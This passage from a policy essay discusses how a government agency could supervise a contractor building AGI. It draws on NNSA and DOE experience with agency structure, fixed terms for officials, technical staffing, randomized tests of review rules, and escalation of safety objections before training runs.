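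The facility also costs far more than $1 billion, so Wright's changes leave its reviews in place. Any harm from the cuts would more likely appear in smaller projects, where a $50 million overrun attracts little attention.

### The agency behind an AGI project

A government that hired a contractor to build AGI would have to decide which agency should supervise the contractor. An existing department would have security staff, lawyers and a secretary with access to the President, but AGI would compete with its other work. A new agency could concentrate on AGI but would spend its first years hiring. NNSA's experience gives the most reason to avoid a compromise in which a new agency inside a department has its own head but the department's staff keep overlapping powers. If Congress chose that option anyway, it could specify which decisions the secretary may overrule and require the secretary to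 do so in writing.

Whichever agency the government chose, one official would need the authority to accept the project's risks and enough time in the job to answer for the results. The six-year term proposed by the Augustine-Mies panel would help. Leone reported in Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor that the 2020 reviewers also favoured a fixed term for NNSA's head. But in AI, a fixed term would make it harder to replace an official who turned out to be wrong about the technology.

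The agency would also need more technical staff than NNSA's example suggests. In 2020 NNSA had about 1,900 federal employees and more than 55,000 contractor employees, or one official for every 29. At that ratio, an AGI operator with 3,000 employees would have about 100 federal overseers, and many of them would handle money, buildings and legal work. Congress could set a minimum number of officials who can run and interpret model tests, so that a later cut in paperwork didn't remove the evaluators too. Because AI skills go out of date quickly, these officials could spend part of each year working at the site, as Barela and colleagues proposed for headquarters staff.

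Some rules would still be useless, and the agency should be able to find out which. Suppose it required two reviews of every small training run and suspected that the second added nothing. It could drop the second review for half of these runs, chosen at random, and check a sample from both groups for missed problems. Random selection would avoid the bias in DOE's planned comparison. The method would suit only small, low-risk runs, because a single missed problem in a large run could cause a disaster.

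Disputes need a named person to settle them, a deadline, and a rule in law for what happens if the deadline passes. For example, a request to buy equipment could go ahead after ten days without an answer, but a large training run would wait until any safety objection was answered. Congress should decide in advance whether any of the operator's employees may approve a run, so that two offices don't interpret the rules in opposite ways, as NNSA and the Office of Science did.

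Deciding who should rule on a safety objection is harder. The Augustine-Mies panel found that some safety officials considered safety in isolation, even if the mission suffered, which is an argument for giving the decision to whoever is responsible for both safety and the mission. But in an AGI project that would be the project head, who would be under pressure to keep training. The agency could let the project head decide ordinary disputes and give its chief safety official the right to take a serious one to the secretary, with the training run on hold until the secretary decided.
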